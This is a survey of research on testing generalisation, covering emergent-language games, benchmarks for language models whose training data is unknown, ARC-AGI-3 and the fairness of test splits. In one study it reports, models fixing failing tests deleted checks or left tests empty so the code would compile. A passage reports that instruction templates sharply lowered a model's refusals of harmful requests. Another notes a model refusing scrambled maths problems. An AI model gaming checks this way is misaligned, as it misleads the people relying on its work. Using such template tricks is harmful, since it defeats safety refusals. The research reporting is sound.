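Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used a reconstruction game to test agents on new combinations of attribute values. Each input has two to four attributes, and each attribute has between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender describes the input in a message of fixed length, and the receiver must name the value of every attribute. The agents trained on a random 90% of the possible combinations. The researchers then used the other 10% to test only the pairs of agents that had become almost perfect on the training data.

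Agents did better on new combinations when there were more possible inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Their accuracy on new combinations was zero with two attributes of 10 values each, even for smaller networks, but almost perfect with two attributes of 100 values each.

A larger input space also provides more training examples. To separate the effect of the space's size from that of the number of examples, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs from each of three spaces of different sizes and trained on 9,000 of them. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on new combinations.

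| Values per attribute | Possible inputs | Combinatorial coverage | Training examples per value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 90% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 46% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 23% | 45 | 22.8% |

The amount of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Neither can coverage, because the agents that scored zero had also trained on 90% of the combinations. In their small space, each value occurred with only about nine values of the other attribute, compared with about 90 in the large space. So few pairings give the agents little evidence that the attributes are independent and make it easy to memorise whole inputs.

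Chaabouni and colleagues conclude from this that researchers who test networks on small artificial datasets should repeat the test with a much larger and more varied set of inputs before deciding that a network needs a special architecture to generalise. They name the SCAN experiments as an example, and the later success with added verbs supports their advice.

Agents can also overfit to each other. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training loss of a signalling game into two parts. One depends on how much information the messages carry about the input, and the other on how well the sender's and receiver's uses of the messages match. In the standard game, the second part kept falling on the training data but rose on the test data.

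### Three measures of compositionality

When agents pass the test on new combinations, the obvious explanation is that they use a compositional code, with separate symbols for separate attributes. Passing alone does not show this, so Chaabouni and colleagues checked with three measures, one standard and two of their own.

**Topographic similarity** measures whether similar inputs get similar messages. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between the number of attributes on which the two inputs differ and the number of edits needed to turn one input's message into the other's.

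**Positional disentanglement** measures whether each position in the message is about a single attribute. For a message of length L, it is

(1/L) × Σ_j [I(s_j; first) − I(s_j; second)] / H(s_j).

Here I(s_j; first) is the information, in bits, that the symbol in position j gives about the attribute it reveals most about. I(s_j; second) is the same quantity for the attribute it reveals second most about. H(s_j) is the entropy of the position, the total information its symbol carries.

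**Bag-of-symbols disentanglement** ignores the order of symbols. It uses the same formula but replaces the symbol in each position with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message, and it averages over the vocabulary. It suits codes in which order doesn't change the meaning, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

If two attributes, a and b, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, one code could send (a, b) and another could send (a, a XOR b), where a XOR b is 1 if the attributes differ and 0 if they match.

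| | Code (a, b) | Code (a, a XOR b) |
|---|---|---|
| Message for a = 0, b = 0 | 00 | 00 |
| Message for a = 0, b = 1 | 01 | 01 |
| Message for a = 1, b = 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Message for a = 1, b = 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |

In the second code, the first position gives one bit about a and none about b, so it scores 1. The second position scores 0 because, on its own, it leaves a and b each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average is 0.5, even though the code loses no information. The receiver reads a from the first symbol and gets b by checking whether the two symbols differ.

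The measures can also differ on which code is more compositional. The first code scores 0 on the bag-of-symbols measure because a single 1 in the message could belong to either attribute. The second scores higher because two identical symbols always mean that b is 0.

### Does generalisation need a compositional code?

Chaabouni and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy on new combinations in 141 settings, which differed in the number of attributes and values, the vocabulary and the message length. At least one of the measures correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4 settings. They made 423 comparisons at the 1% level, so chance alone would produce about four significant results.

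However, most settings had only ten runs, so a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level. Stronger evidence comes from one setting with many successful runs, where codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Across all settings, though, nine out of ten codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement had accuracy above 80%.

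Chaabouni and colleagues examined how an imperfectly compositional code can work by shuffling symbols between messages and checking what the receiver still got right. One code used three positions for two attributes and had a positional score of 0.70. The receiver named the first attribute correctly 89% of the time with only the third symbol intact, and the second attribute 68% of the time with only the second symbol intact. The first symbol was useless alone but resolved the cases that the others left ambiguous. A second code, with a score of 0.05, generalised just as well, although no single symbol let the receiver name either attribute correctly more than 8% of the time.

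Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argue that the usefulness of a compositional code depends on the task. They wrote two codes by hand for inputs with two attributes of 31 values each. The compositional code sends the two values, while the entangled code sends their difference and sum modulo 31, so 20 and 15 become 5 and 4. They trained receivers on two tasks and tested them on new combinations of values.

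| | Task: name the two values | Task: give their difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional code | 97% | 6% |
| Entangled code | 8% | 97% |

Each code generalises when its symbols match the required answers. But the compositional code was far better on the kind of task that Chaabouni and colleagues had used (left column), so the experiment does not explain how their agents did so well with entangled codes. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It describes ways of scrambling a compositional code that networks learn easily but people do not, so a measure based on what people can read would not detect the structure.

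Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, object to the test itself because when agents train on a random 90% of combinations, every value appears in many contexts. They repeated the game with 100 values per attribute but let the value 0 occur in only three training examples, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They tested the agents separately on new combinations of the other values and on the remaining combinations containing 0.

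| | Ordinary values | Combinations with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents like those of Chaabouni and colleagues | 91% | 0% |
| Agents with a modified attention mechanism | 98% | 42% |

All runs whose codes had low positional disentanglement or low topographic similarity failed on the combinations with 0, and so did some runs with high scores. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, which is almost the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

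Auersperger and Pecina's evidence for "necessary" has a weakness, because the modified agents had both more compositional codes and better scores, and the architecture could have caused both. When they gave the original type of receiver perfectly compositional messages written by hand, it averaged 44% on combinations with 0, while the modified type averaged 100%. The poor results therefore came partly from the receiver. They also accept that one or two examples may be too few for a network to learn what a symbol means, which is the same objection that critics raised to the "jump" test.

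Another reply is that the measures are flawed. According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), topographic similarity penalises codes that have several forms for the same meaning, and compositional structure helps generalisation after accounting for this variation. Positional disentanglement has a similar flaw. Suppose a position encodes only one two-valued attribute, but the sender chooses at random between two synonyms for each value. The position then carries two bits, only one of which is about the attribute, so it scores 0.5.

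*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adds that more regular codes generalise better early in training, but the correlation disappears once the codes are regular enough to generalise reliably. Chaabouni and colleagues examined only agents that had finished training, so they could have missed the earlier correlation. By contrast, *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that agents in conventional signalling models learn no compositional signalling, and builds models in which they do.

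The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Agents can handle random new combinations with codes that score badly on all three measures, but neither side has shown that such a code works for a value the agents have rarely seen. A tester should therefore not use a compositionality score in place of a test on new combinations, and should report how often each part occurred in training.

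Compositional codes have a clearer advantage when new agents have to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues kept trained senders fixed and trained new receivers on their messages. Positional disentanglement correlated with the new receivers' accuracy on new combinations, at 0.80 for receivers of the original type and 0.50 for receivers with a different architecture. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents with non-compositional codes did only modestly worse on held-out data. But a compositional sender trained to compare the elasticity of two balls was also useful for a new task, comparing one ball's elasticity with the other's friction. With that sender fixed, a new receiver reached 93.8% on the new task, more than pairs of agents trained on it from scratch.

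### Changing the game

Researchers can change a game that rewards shortcuts. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) compares three versions of a game with pictures of coloured shapes. In the reference game, the sender identifies a single picture, for example of a red triangle. In the set-reference game, the sender identifies a group of pictures that fit a concept, such as all the red triangles. The concept game also uses a group, but the sender and receiver see different pictures, so a message about particular images is useless.

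On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agents' messages scored 0.04 for how closely they matched concepts in the reference game, 0.59 in the set-reference game and 0.66 in the concept game. Accuracy on unseen concepts fell across the same three games, from 98% to 87% to 75%, although the last two games also used harder concepts, such as "blue or rectangle".

So the agents from the reference game had passed a test on held-out combinations of colour and shape, even though their messages hardly depended on either. Mu and Goodman exposed the problem by moving trained agents to the other games without further training. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in these games.

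| Tested on | Trained on reference | Trained on set reference | Trained on concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| Set reference | 56% | 90% | 83% |
| Concept | 50% | 90% | 82% |

The reference agents were tested only on colour–shape combinations, so unfamiliar concepts cannot explain the drop. Agents trained on the reference game also did worse with photographs of birds, falling from 91% to 64% and 56%.

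Even the better codes were not fully systematic. Mu and Goodman trained a separate model to combine the agents' messages for two concepts, such as "green" and "triangle", into a message for their combination. On new combinations in the concept game, receivers scored 70% with these constructed messages and 84% with the sender's own. In one example, the sender's message for green triangles reused symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle".

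Hiding information from the agents may help in other tasks too. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports that, in a preregistered experiment on arithmetic tasks with sixty groups of agents, hiding part of the evidence drove generalisation to new combinations. The agents exchanged lists of continuous numbers, so the result may not hold for discrete symbols.

### Agents built on language models

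Since 2025, researchers have also had large language models play these games. The models learn from their prompts and notes during the game, while their weights stay fixed. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The receiver chose among four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

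The most accurate agents in the first experiment shared a public table of past successes and reached 82.7%. Their topographic similarity was about zero, which suggests that their language was a list of memorised names. Agents that saw only their last 20 rounds reached 66%, although on average three-quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver used the candidates to work out which object was meant. If the eight objects shared four messages in pairs, a receiver could still score 79% this way, because the other member of the pair would be among the candidates in only three games out of seven, and the receiver could guess in those games.

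Talebirad and colleagues used all eight objects throughout, so their results concern coordination, not generalisation. The warning about small input spaces applies especially here, because an agent can write down eight names in a short note.

Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, used a larger space of objects and did hold some out. Their sender was GLM-5 and their receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the agents could not rely on being copies of one model. Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, giving 4,096 objects. The sender had 12 binary symbols to describe an object, exactly enough for three per letter, and the receiver chose among eight candidates. After each batch of games, another language model rewrote each agent's instructions based on its results.

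Before judging the score, Anand and colleagues calculated how often a shortcut would succeed. If each letter has its own block of three symbols, an object with a repeated letter produces a repeated block. A receiver that has not learned any letter's code can still rule out every candidate with a different pattern of repeats. This strategy would succeed 58.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the shortcut alone could explain a score as far above chance as 55%.

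The best agents scored 90.6% on held-out objects, well above both figures. They could do this without access to past rounds because their instructions spelled out the code. The code had a positional disentanglement of 0.85. It numbered the letters in binary, so the models probably drew on what they already knew about numbers and did not have to discover the idea of a positional code.

In a second game, messages were too short to give each letter its own block of symbols. There were 216 objects of three letters and only eight binary symbols per message, so the agents needed a code that treats the whole object as one base-six number and writes it in binary. At first the best agents scored only 11.2%, compared with 5% for guessing. When Anand and colleagues gave the receiver the sender's rule, it scored 96.8%, so it could apply the rule but could not work it out from the few successful games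 in its memory. Penalising the sender for reusing messages, keeping successful games in the receiver's memory and optimising the sender first led to a working code in some runs. Even a perfect code of this kind scores only 0.33 on positional disentanglement, although a single rule covers every object.

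## Testing language models whose training data is unknown

The tests described so far require knowing what the training data contained. Lake and Baroni knew that "jump twice" was new to their networks because they had removed it themselves. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a large language model was trained on, so they can't tell which combinations were missing. The model may answer a question correctly by applying the intended rule or by recalling a copy of the question from its training data. This uncertainty also applies to the prompted models that solved SCAN.

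Testers have four main substitutes for a held-out combination, and each depends on an assumption.

| What the tester does | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|
| Changes details that should not matter | All versions are equally hard |
| Plants or removes a suspected cue | The edit affects the correct answer only as intended |
| Compares public material with private material | The two differ only in how familiar they are |
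| Invents new tasks | The training data contained nothing very similar |

### Changing details that should not matter

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a short puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers. The last column shows what a model would answer if it added up the siblings in the puzzle.

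| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer | Brothers + sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In 60 trials per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on version 4 and almost always wrong on version 3. Two obvious shortcuts do not explain this. A model that left Alice out of the count would get all four versions wrong. One that added the two numbers would be right on version 3 and wrong on version 4, the reverse of what happened. So GPT-4 was not applying one rule to every version, but the scores do not show what it did instead.

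Four versions are also too few to show which change caused the model's errors. The versions differ in word order as well as in their numbers, since versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety a key limitation.

To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers kept the puzzle's opening and changed the question, for example to how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on these controls, so they could handle the arithmetic and the family relations separately.

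The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved it almost every time, even when it was about Bob instead of Alice, but did badly on an unpublished version that mentioned both children. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could cause such a pattern, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did badly on the version with both children. This result makes their explanation plausible but does not prove that Claude was trained on the puzzle.

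Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, did better than plain language models. Across three other versions of the puzzle, the largest plain models averaged well below 20%, while the larger reasoning models mostly averaged between 30% and 60%. Many still did much better with some numbers than with others. The table compares their scores on a version about friends with their scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems.

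| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the three versions, and their scores varied only slightly with the numbers used. The study came out in January 2026, so it does not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

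### GSM-Symbolic and larger numbers

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built an earlier test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, from 100 school maths problems in a popular benchmark, GSM8K. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 new versions by changing names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence that language models do not really reason.

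Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Fifty versions of one problem are not independent evidence. The scores on the original problems also rest on only 100 questions, so chance alone can easily move the score of a model that is right 80% of the time by up to 8 points in either direction.

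Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which they measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 5, 20 and 300 scores 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5, while one with 8, 45 and 700 scores 5.4. After they controlled for this measure, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, phi-2, also stopped showing a significant drop when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which they found no better explanation of the drop than patterns learned from the training data.

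A non-significant drop could still be real. All 20 models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nezhurina and colleagues note that GPT-4o already handled the GSM-Symbolic problems well. The weakness may therefore never have been common among strong models, and neither study provides evidence of it in strong models from late 2026.

### The same problem in a different form

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty with arithmetic by keeping the numbers fixed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, they scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text back and forth across a grid. Where necessary, the prompt explained how to undo the change.

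Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the smaller open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer, which should not be counted as a failure of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The small losses show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini could usually unscramble and solve the problems, but the problems may not have been new to them. Both competitions took place before these models came out, so a model could have passed by unscrambling a problem and remembering the answer to the original.

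*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models can sometimes recognise a well-known type of puzzle even after it has been translated into abstract logical formulas. This is different from recalling a stored answer, because recovering the puzzle takes reasoning, but it means that a problem that looks new can still have a familiar structure.

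*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models also did worse when the same underlying problem came with a richer story of everyday details, though Claude 4.5 changed little. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that sensitivity to form had become small in some leading models by the first half of 2026 but had not disappeared.

### Planting a cue

Testers can add a suspected cue to a question without knowing how often it occurred in training. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests built from MultiNLI and HANS. The negation test adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. Other tests insert repetitive phrases or rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it answered directly and when it was prompted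 to reason step by step.

| Test | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| Lexical overlap, conflict cases | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Subsequence, conflict cases | 73.5% | 61.3% |
| Constituent, conflict cases | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Added negation | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| Added repetitive phrases | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Biblical style | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but for GPT-4 it helped on some tests and made the subsequence score worse. Weaker models had larger problems. LLaMA2-13B scored 95.9% on the matched cases for the constituent heuristic and 0.8% on the conflict cases, so it almost always answered "entailment".

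The negation test may be partly unfair, because Yuan and colleagues assume that adding a true statement cannot change the label. A careful reader might decide that a premise that doesn't mention colours does not entail a hypothesis ending in "and green is not red". GPT-4 could have lost points for making the same judgement. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

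### Sentence patterns and topics

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and Meta tested for a cue that few testers would think of: whether models link the grammatical pattern of a sentence to its topic. In their example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located. It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

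They first created the link themselves, by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on facts in which each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. They could then hold out combinations of pattern and topic. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same topic | Pattern from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| With synonyms | 93% | 42% |
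| With antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| With random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrased, with a new pattern | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the trained answer even when antonyms reversed the sentence's meaning, so its answers depended little on that meaning. However, the grammatical pattern alone cannot explain the results, because accuracy fell to 13% with random words in the right pattern but was still 84% with a paraphrase in a different pattern. The experiment shows that the model relied on how a topic was usually worded, but it is less clear that it relied on the grammar of that wording.

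For existing models, Shaib and colleagues had to guess which pairings were familiar. If a model answered an item correctly with a given prompt template, they counted that pairing as familiar, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. When they substituted synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets was 69% on familiar pairings and 36% on unfamiliar ones.

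This comparison is partly circular. A template that confuses a model for any reason will end up in the unfamiliar group, and replacing a few words with synonyms will probably not make it less confusing, so one would expect a gap even if the model had no link between grammar and topic. OLMo-2-7B's drop from 85% to 48% is easier to interpret because this model is known to have trained on the data, but the groups were formed the same way. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on.

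They also added familiar instruction templates to 1,000 harmful requests. Placing one template before the requests reduced OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. When synonyms replaced the template's words but kept its grammatical pattern, the model still refused 35.7% of the requests. The exact words seem to have mattered much more than the pattern. The study did not include reasoning models, so it does not show whether the effect persists in the leading models of late 2026.

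### Riddles without the trick

Researchers can test newer models for a suspected shortcut by keeping a cue's form while removing its usual meaning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed. A model that treats anything resembling a riddle as a trick question should do well on the originals and badly on the altered versions.

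| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle contained a trick that was not there. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original riddles interfered with the models' answers to the altered ones.

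The nine models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all answered without extended reasoning. The shortcut therefore persisted into 2026, at least in that setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it far less often than the others and scored 91% overall. Models that reason at length might notice that the trick is missing, but the experiment did not test this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Testers can use private material, which a model has almost certainly not seen, or material published after the model's training data was collected, as LiveCodeBench does with programming problems. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) compares two database programs, LevelDB and SAP HANA. LevelDB is open source, so its code and tests are almost certainly in the training data of large models. SAP HANA is a commercial product whose code is secret.

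Four models wrote tests for each program. The researchers then planted small bugs in the program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and measured the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score. This score is harder to inflate than the share of lines that the tests run, since a test can run a line without checking the result.

| | LevelDB, source code only | SAP HANA, source code only | SAP HANA, with dependency files |
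|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 10.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 2.4% | 10.6% |

A reduced set of human-written tests for SAP HANA scored 30.4%. Bekmyradov and colleagues conclude that the models remembered LevelDB and could not generalise to unfamiliar code. One generated test was almost a copy of an existing LevelDB test.

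Copying LevelDB's own tests cannot explain the perfect scores, because the full test suite caught only 52.8% of the planted bugs. Qwen3-Coder's tests ran only 63% of LevelDB's lines, and a test cannot catch a bug in a line that it never runs. The bugs that counted toward the score must therefore have been confined to part of the program, so a score of 100% does not show that the tests would catch bugs throughout LevelDB.

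The two programs differ in size as well as familiarity, since the SAP HANA component has 70,678 lines of code and LevelDB has 21,207. Giving GPT-5 dependency files, which describe the other code that a program uses, more than doubled its score on SAP HANA but made little difference on LevelDB. Part of the original failure on SAP HANA was therefore due to missing information that a programmer would normally have.

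The models took the clearest shortcut while repairing their tests. Whenever a test failed to compile, the researchers returned the error message and let the model try again, up to ten times. On SAP HANA, the models increasingly got their code to compile by deleting checks or leaving tests empty. An empty test compiles but cannot catch a bug, so this is recognisable as a shortcut even when the training data is unknown.

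All four models date from 2025 and could not explore the code themselves, so their low scores on SAP HANA are weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, which can search a project and run its tests. Bekmyradov and colleagues suggest giving models tools to find the files they need.

### New games

The last substitute is to invent tasks that nobody has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls and the goal. *Schema* (2026) notes that successive levels recombine a game's mechanics into harder puzzles, so the later levels resemble tests on new combinations of familiar parts. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the designers intentionally made different from the public games.

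Keeping the private tasks secret had not been enough to protect the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because those tasks resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The trained model would not have seen the private tasks, but it would have seen so many similar ones that solving them required little adaptation. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's numbering of colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

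ARC-AGI-3 scores reward efficiency as well as success. If a human baseline player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level's score is (h/a)², with a cap slightly above 1. In a game with five levels, level 1 has weight 1 and level 5 has weight 5. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%.

A model that completed all five levels at that rate would score 25%. Trial and error therefore scores poorly, even when it eventually works. The foundation also stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. At the launch in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% overall. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, with five times the human number of actions, would score 0.04 / 15 = 0.27%. The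 leading models could therefore have completed the easy first level of many games and still scored this low.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% by September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task. This harness let the model choose which notes to carry forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness.

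The rise shows that the low scores in March did not reflect a lasting limit of language models. Direct memorisation is unlikely to explain it, because the games are private, although testing models through their developers' servers carries a small risk of leaks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra outperformed people on 96% of levels and built precise symbolic models of the games. In one game, it noted the lengths of the mechanisms and which controls moved them. Such notes are better evidence than the score alone that the model learned the intended rule, because they show it working out how the game behaves. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the system impressive but said that nobody knew how robust this ability was.

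Some of the increase over time may come from a change in the harness. At launch, the model's whole reply carried over to the next turn, whereas the September harness let the model choose which notes to keep. A harness can also contain part of the solution. In an early test on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying three public games. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. Astra's 99.9% shows that the model can play the games with the right harness, but not how much of the strategy came from the harness's designers.

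Training on similar games may explain part of the rise. Developers could see the format from the public games in March and could have generated many more like them. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. Competition entries can be built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so a score in the seventies does not necessarily require general ability. Tufa Labs' score is only roughly comparable to Astra's 62.7%, because competition entries and the leading models are tested on different private sets.

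Two further tests would help separate these explanations. Testers could try the same models on unfamiliar games with a different kind of display and controls, where training on ARC lookalikes should help much less. They could also swap the colours or the controls in games that a model has already solved. A model that works out each game's mechanics should need few extra actions, while one that relies on familiar-looking layouts should do noticeably worse.

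## Checking whether a failure or a pass means what it seems to

A model can fail an OOD test for reasons other than a shortcut, such as training data that didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer (an unfair failure). It can also pass by using a shortcut instead of the intended rule, if the shortcut also gives the right answers on the test (a false pass).

### When the training data leaves the answer open

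*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) uses English adjectives to explain how a test can be unfair. Most adjectives can come before a noun or after "is", as in "the sleepy cat" and "the cat is sleepy". A few can only come after "is", so we say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". A learner that has seen a new adjective only after "is" cannot know whether it can also come before a noun.

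*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a definition for tasks that apply small operations one after another, as in arithmetic. The definition uses a simple, hypothetical learner that is given the order of the operations and the result of every step. For each operation, it memorises which inputs gave which output. Training data is fair if this learner can then solve the whole task, so the data must include every operation with every input it can receive.

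Their small example uses logic. "⇒" (if … then) gives false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. "¬" swaps true (T) and false (F), and "ε" leaves a value as it is.

| Sentence | ⇒ receives | Result | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T, F | false | yes |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T, T | true | yes |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F, F | true | yes |
| F ⇒ εT | F, T | true | yes |
| T ⇒ ¬T | T, F | false | no |
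| T ⇒ εT | T, T | true | no |
| F ⇒ ¬F | F, T | true | no |
| F ⇒ εF | F, F | true | no |

Whether a split is fair depends on which inputs the training examples cover, not on how many examples there are. The four training sentences show "¬" and "ε" with both values and "⇒" with all four pairs, so the split is fair. If a tester instead trains on the six true sentences and holds out the two false ones, the model gets more data but the split is unfair, because "⇒" never receives the pair T and F, and "always answer true" fits every training sentence.

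The star and moon pictures are unfair by this standard, because nothing in them shows that shape, rather than position, is the right cue. The test on the missing cells is still useful. If a network's answers there consistently match the position rule, the tester knows which rule it follows and where it will go wrong. But the tester can't conclude that the network is incapable of learning shape.

Geiger and colleagues then built a hard but fair inference task from artificial sentences with quantifiers and negation, such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". They trained networks on 500,000 pairs and also gave them the right answers for the parts of each sentence. An LSTM reached 98.4% on the training pairs but only 52.5% on new ones, where guessing would score about 33%. Two networks designed to combine the two sentences piece by piece reached 80.2% and 90.3%. Making the networks larger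 did not help, so Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to the architecture. However, their definition of fairness favours the piece-by-piece designs, because it assumes a learner with the way the pieces fit together already built in, while an LSTM has to learn it.

Jabbar and colleagues applied the same idea to COGS, where Kim and Linzen had found that networks did well on some new uses of words but almost always failed on new sentence structures. In one of the easier cases, the name "Paula" occurs in training only by itself, with its formula, while other names occur as subjects and objects. In one of the hard cases, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. The difference is that the training data shows what other names can do, whereas it contains no phrase of the second kind in a subject. On ReCOGS, a revised version of the benchmark,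 Jabbar and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the evidence:

| Change to the training data | What the test requires | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" has a formula shaped like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 3% |
| No name occurs as a subject | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 22% |
| Phrases with "beside" occur in subjects | Subjects like "the cake on the plate" | 4% | 87% |

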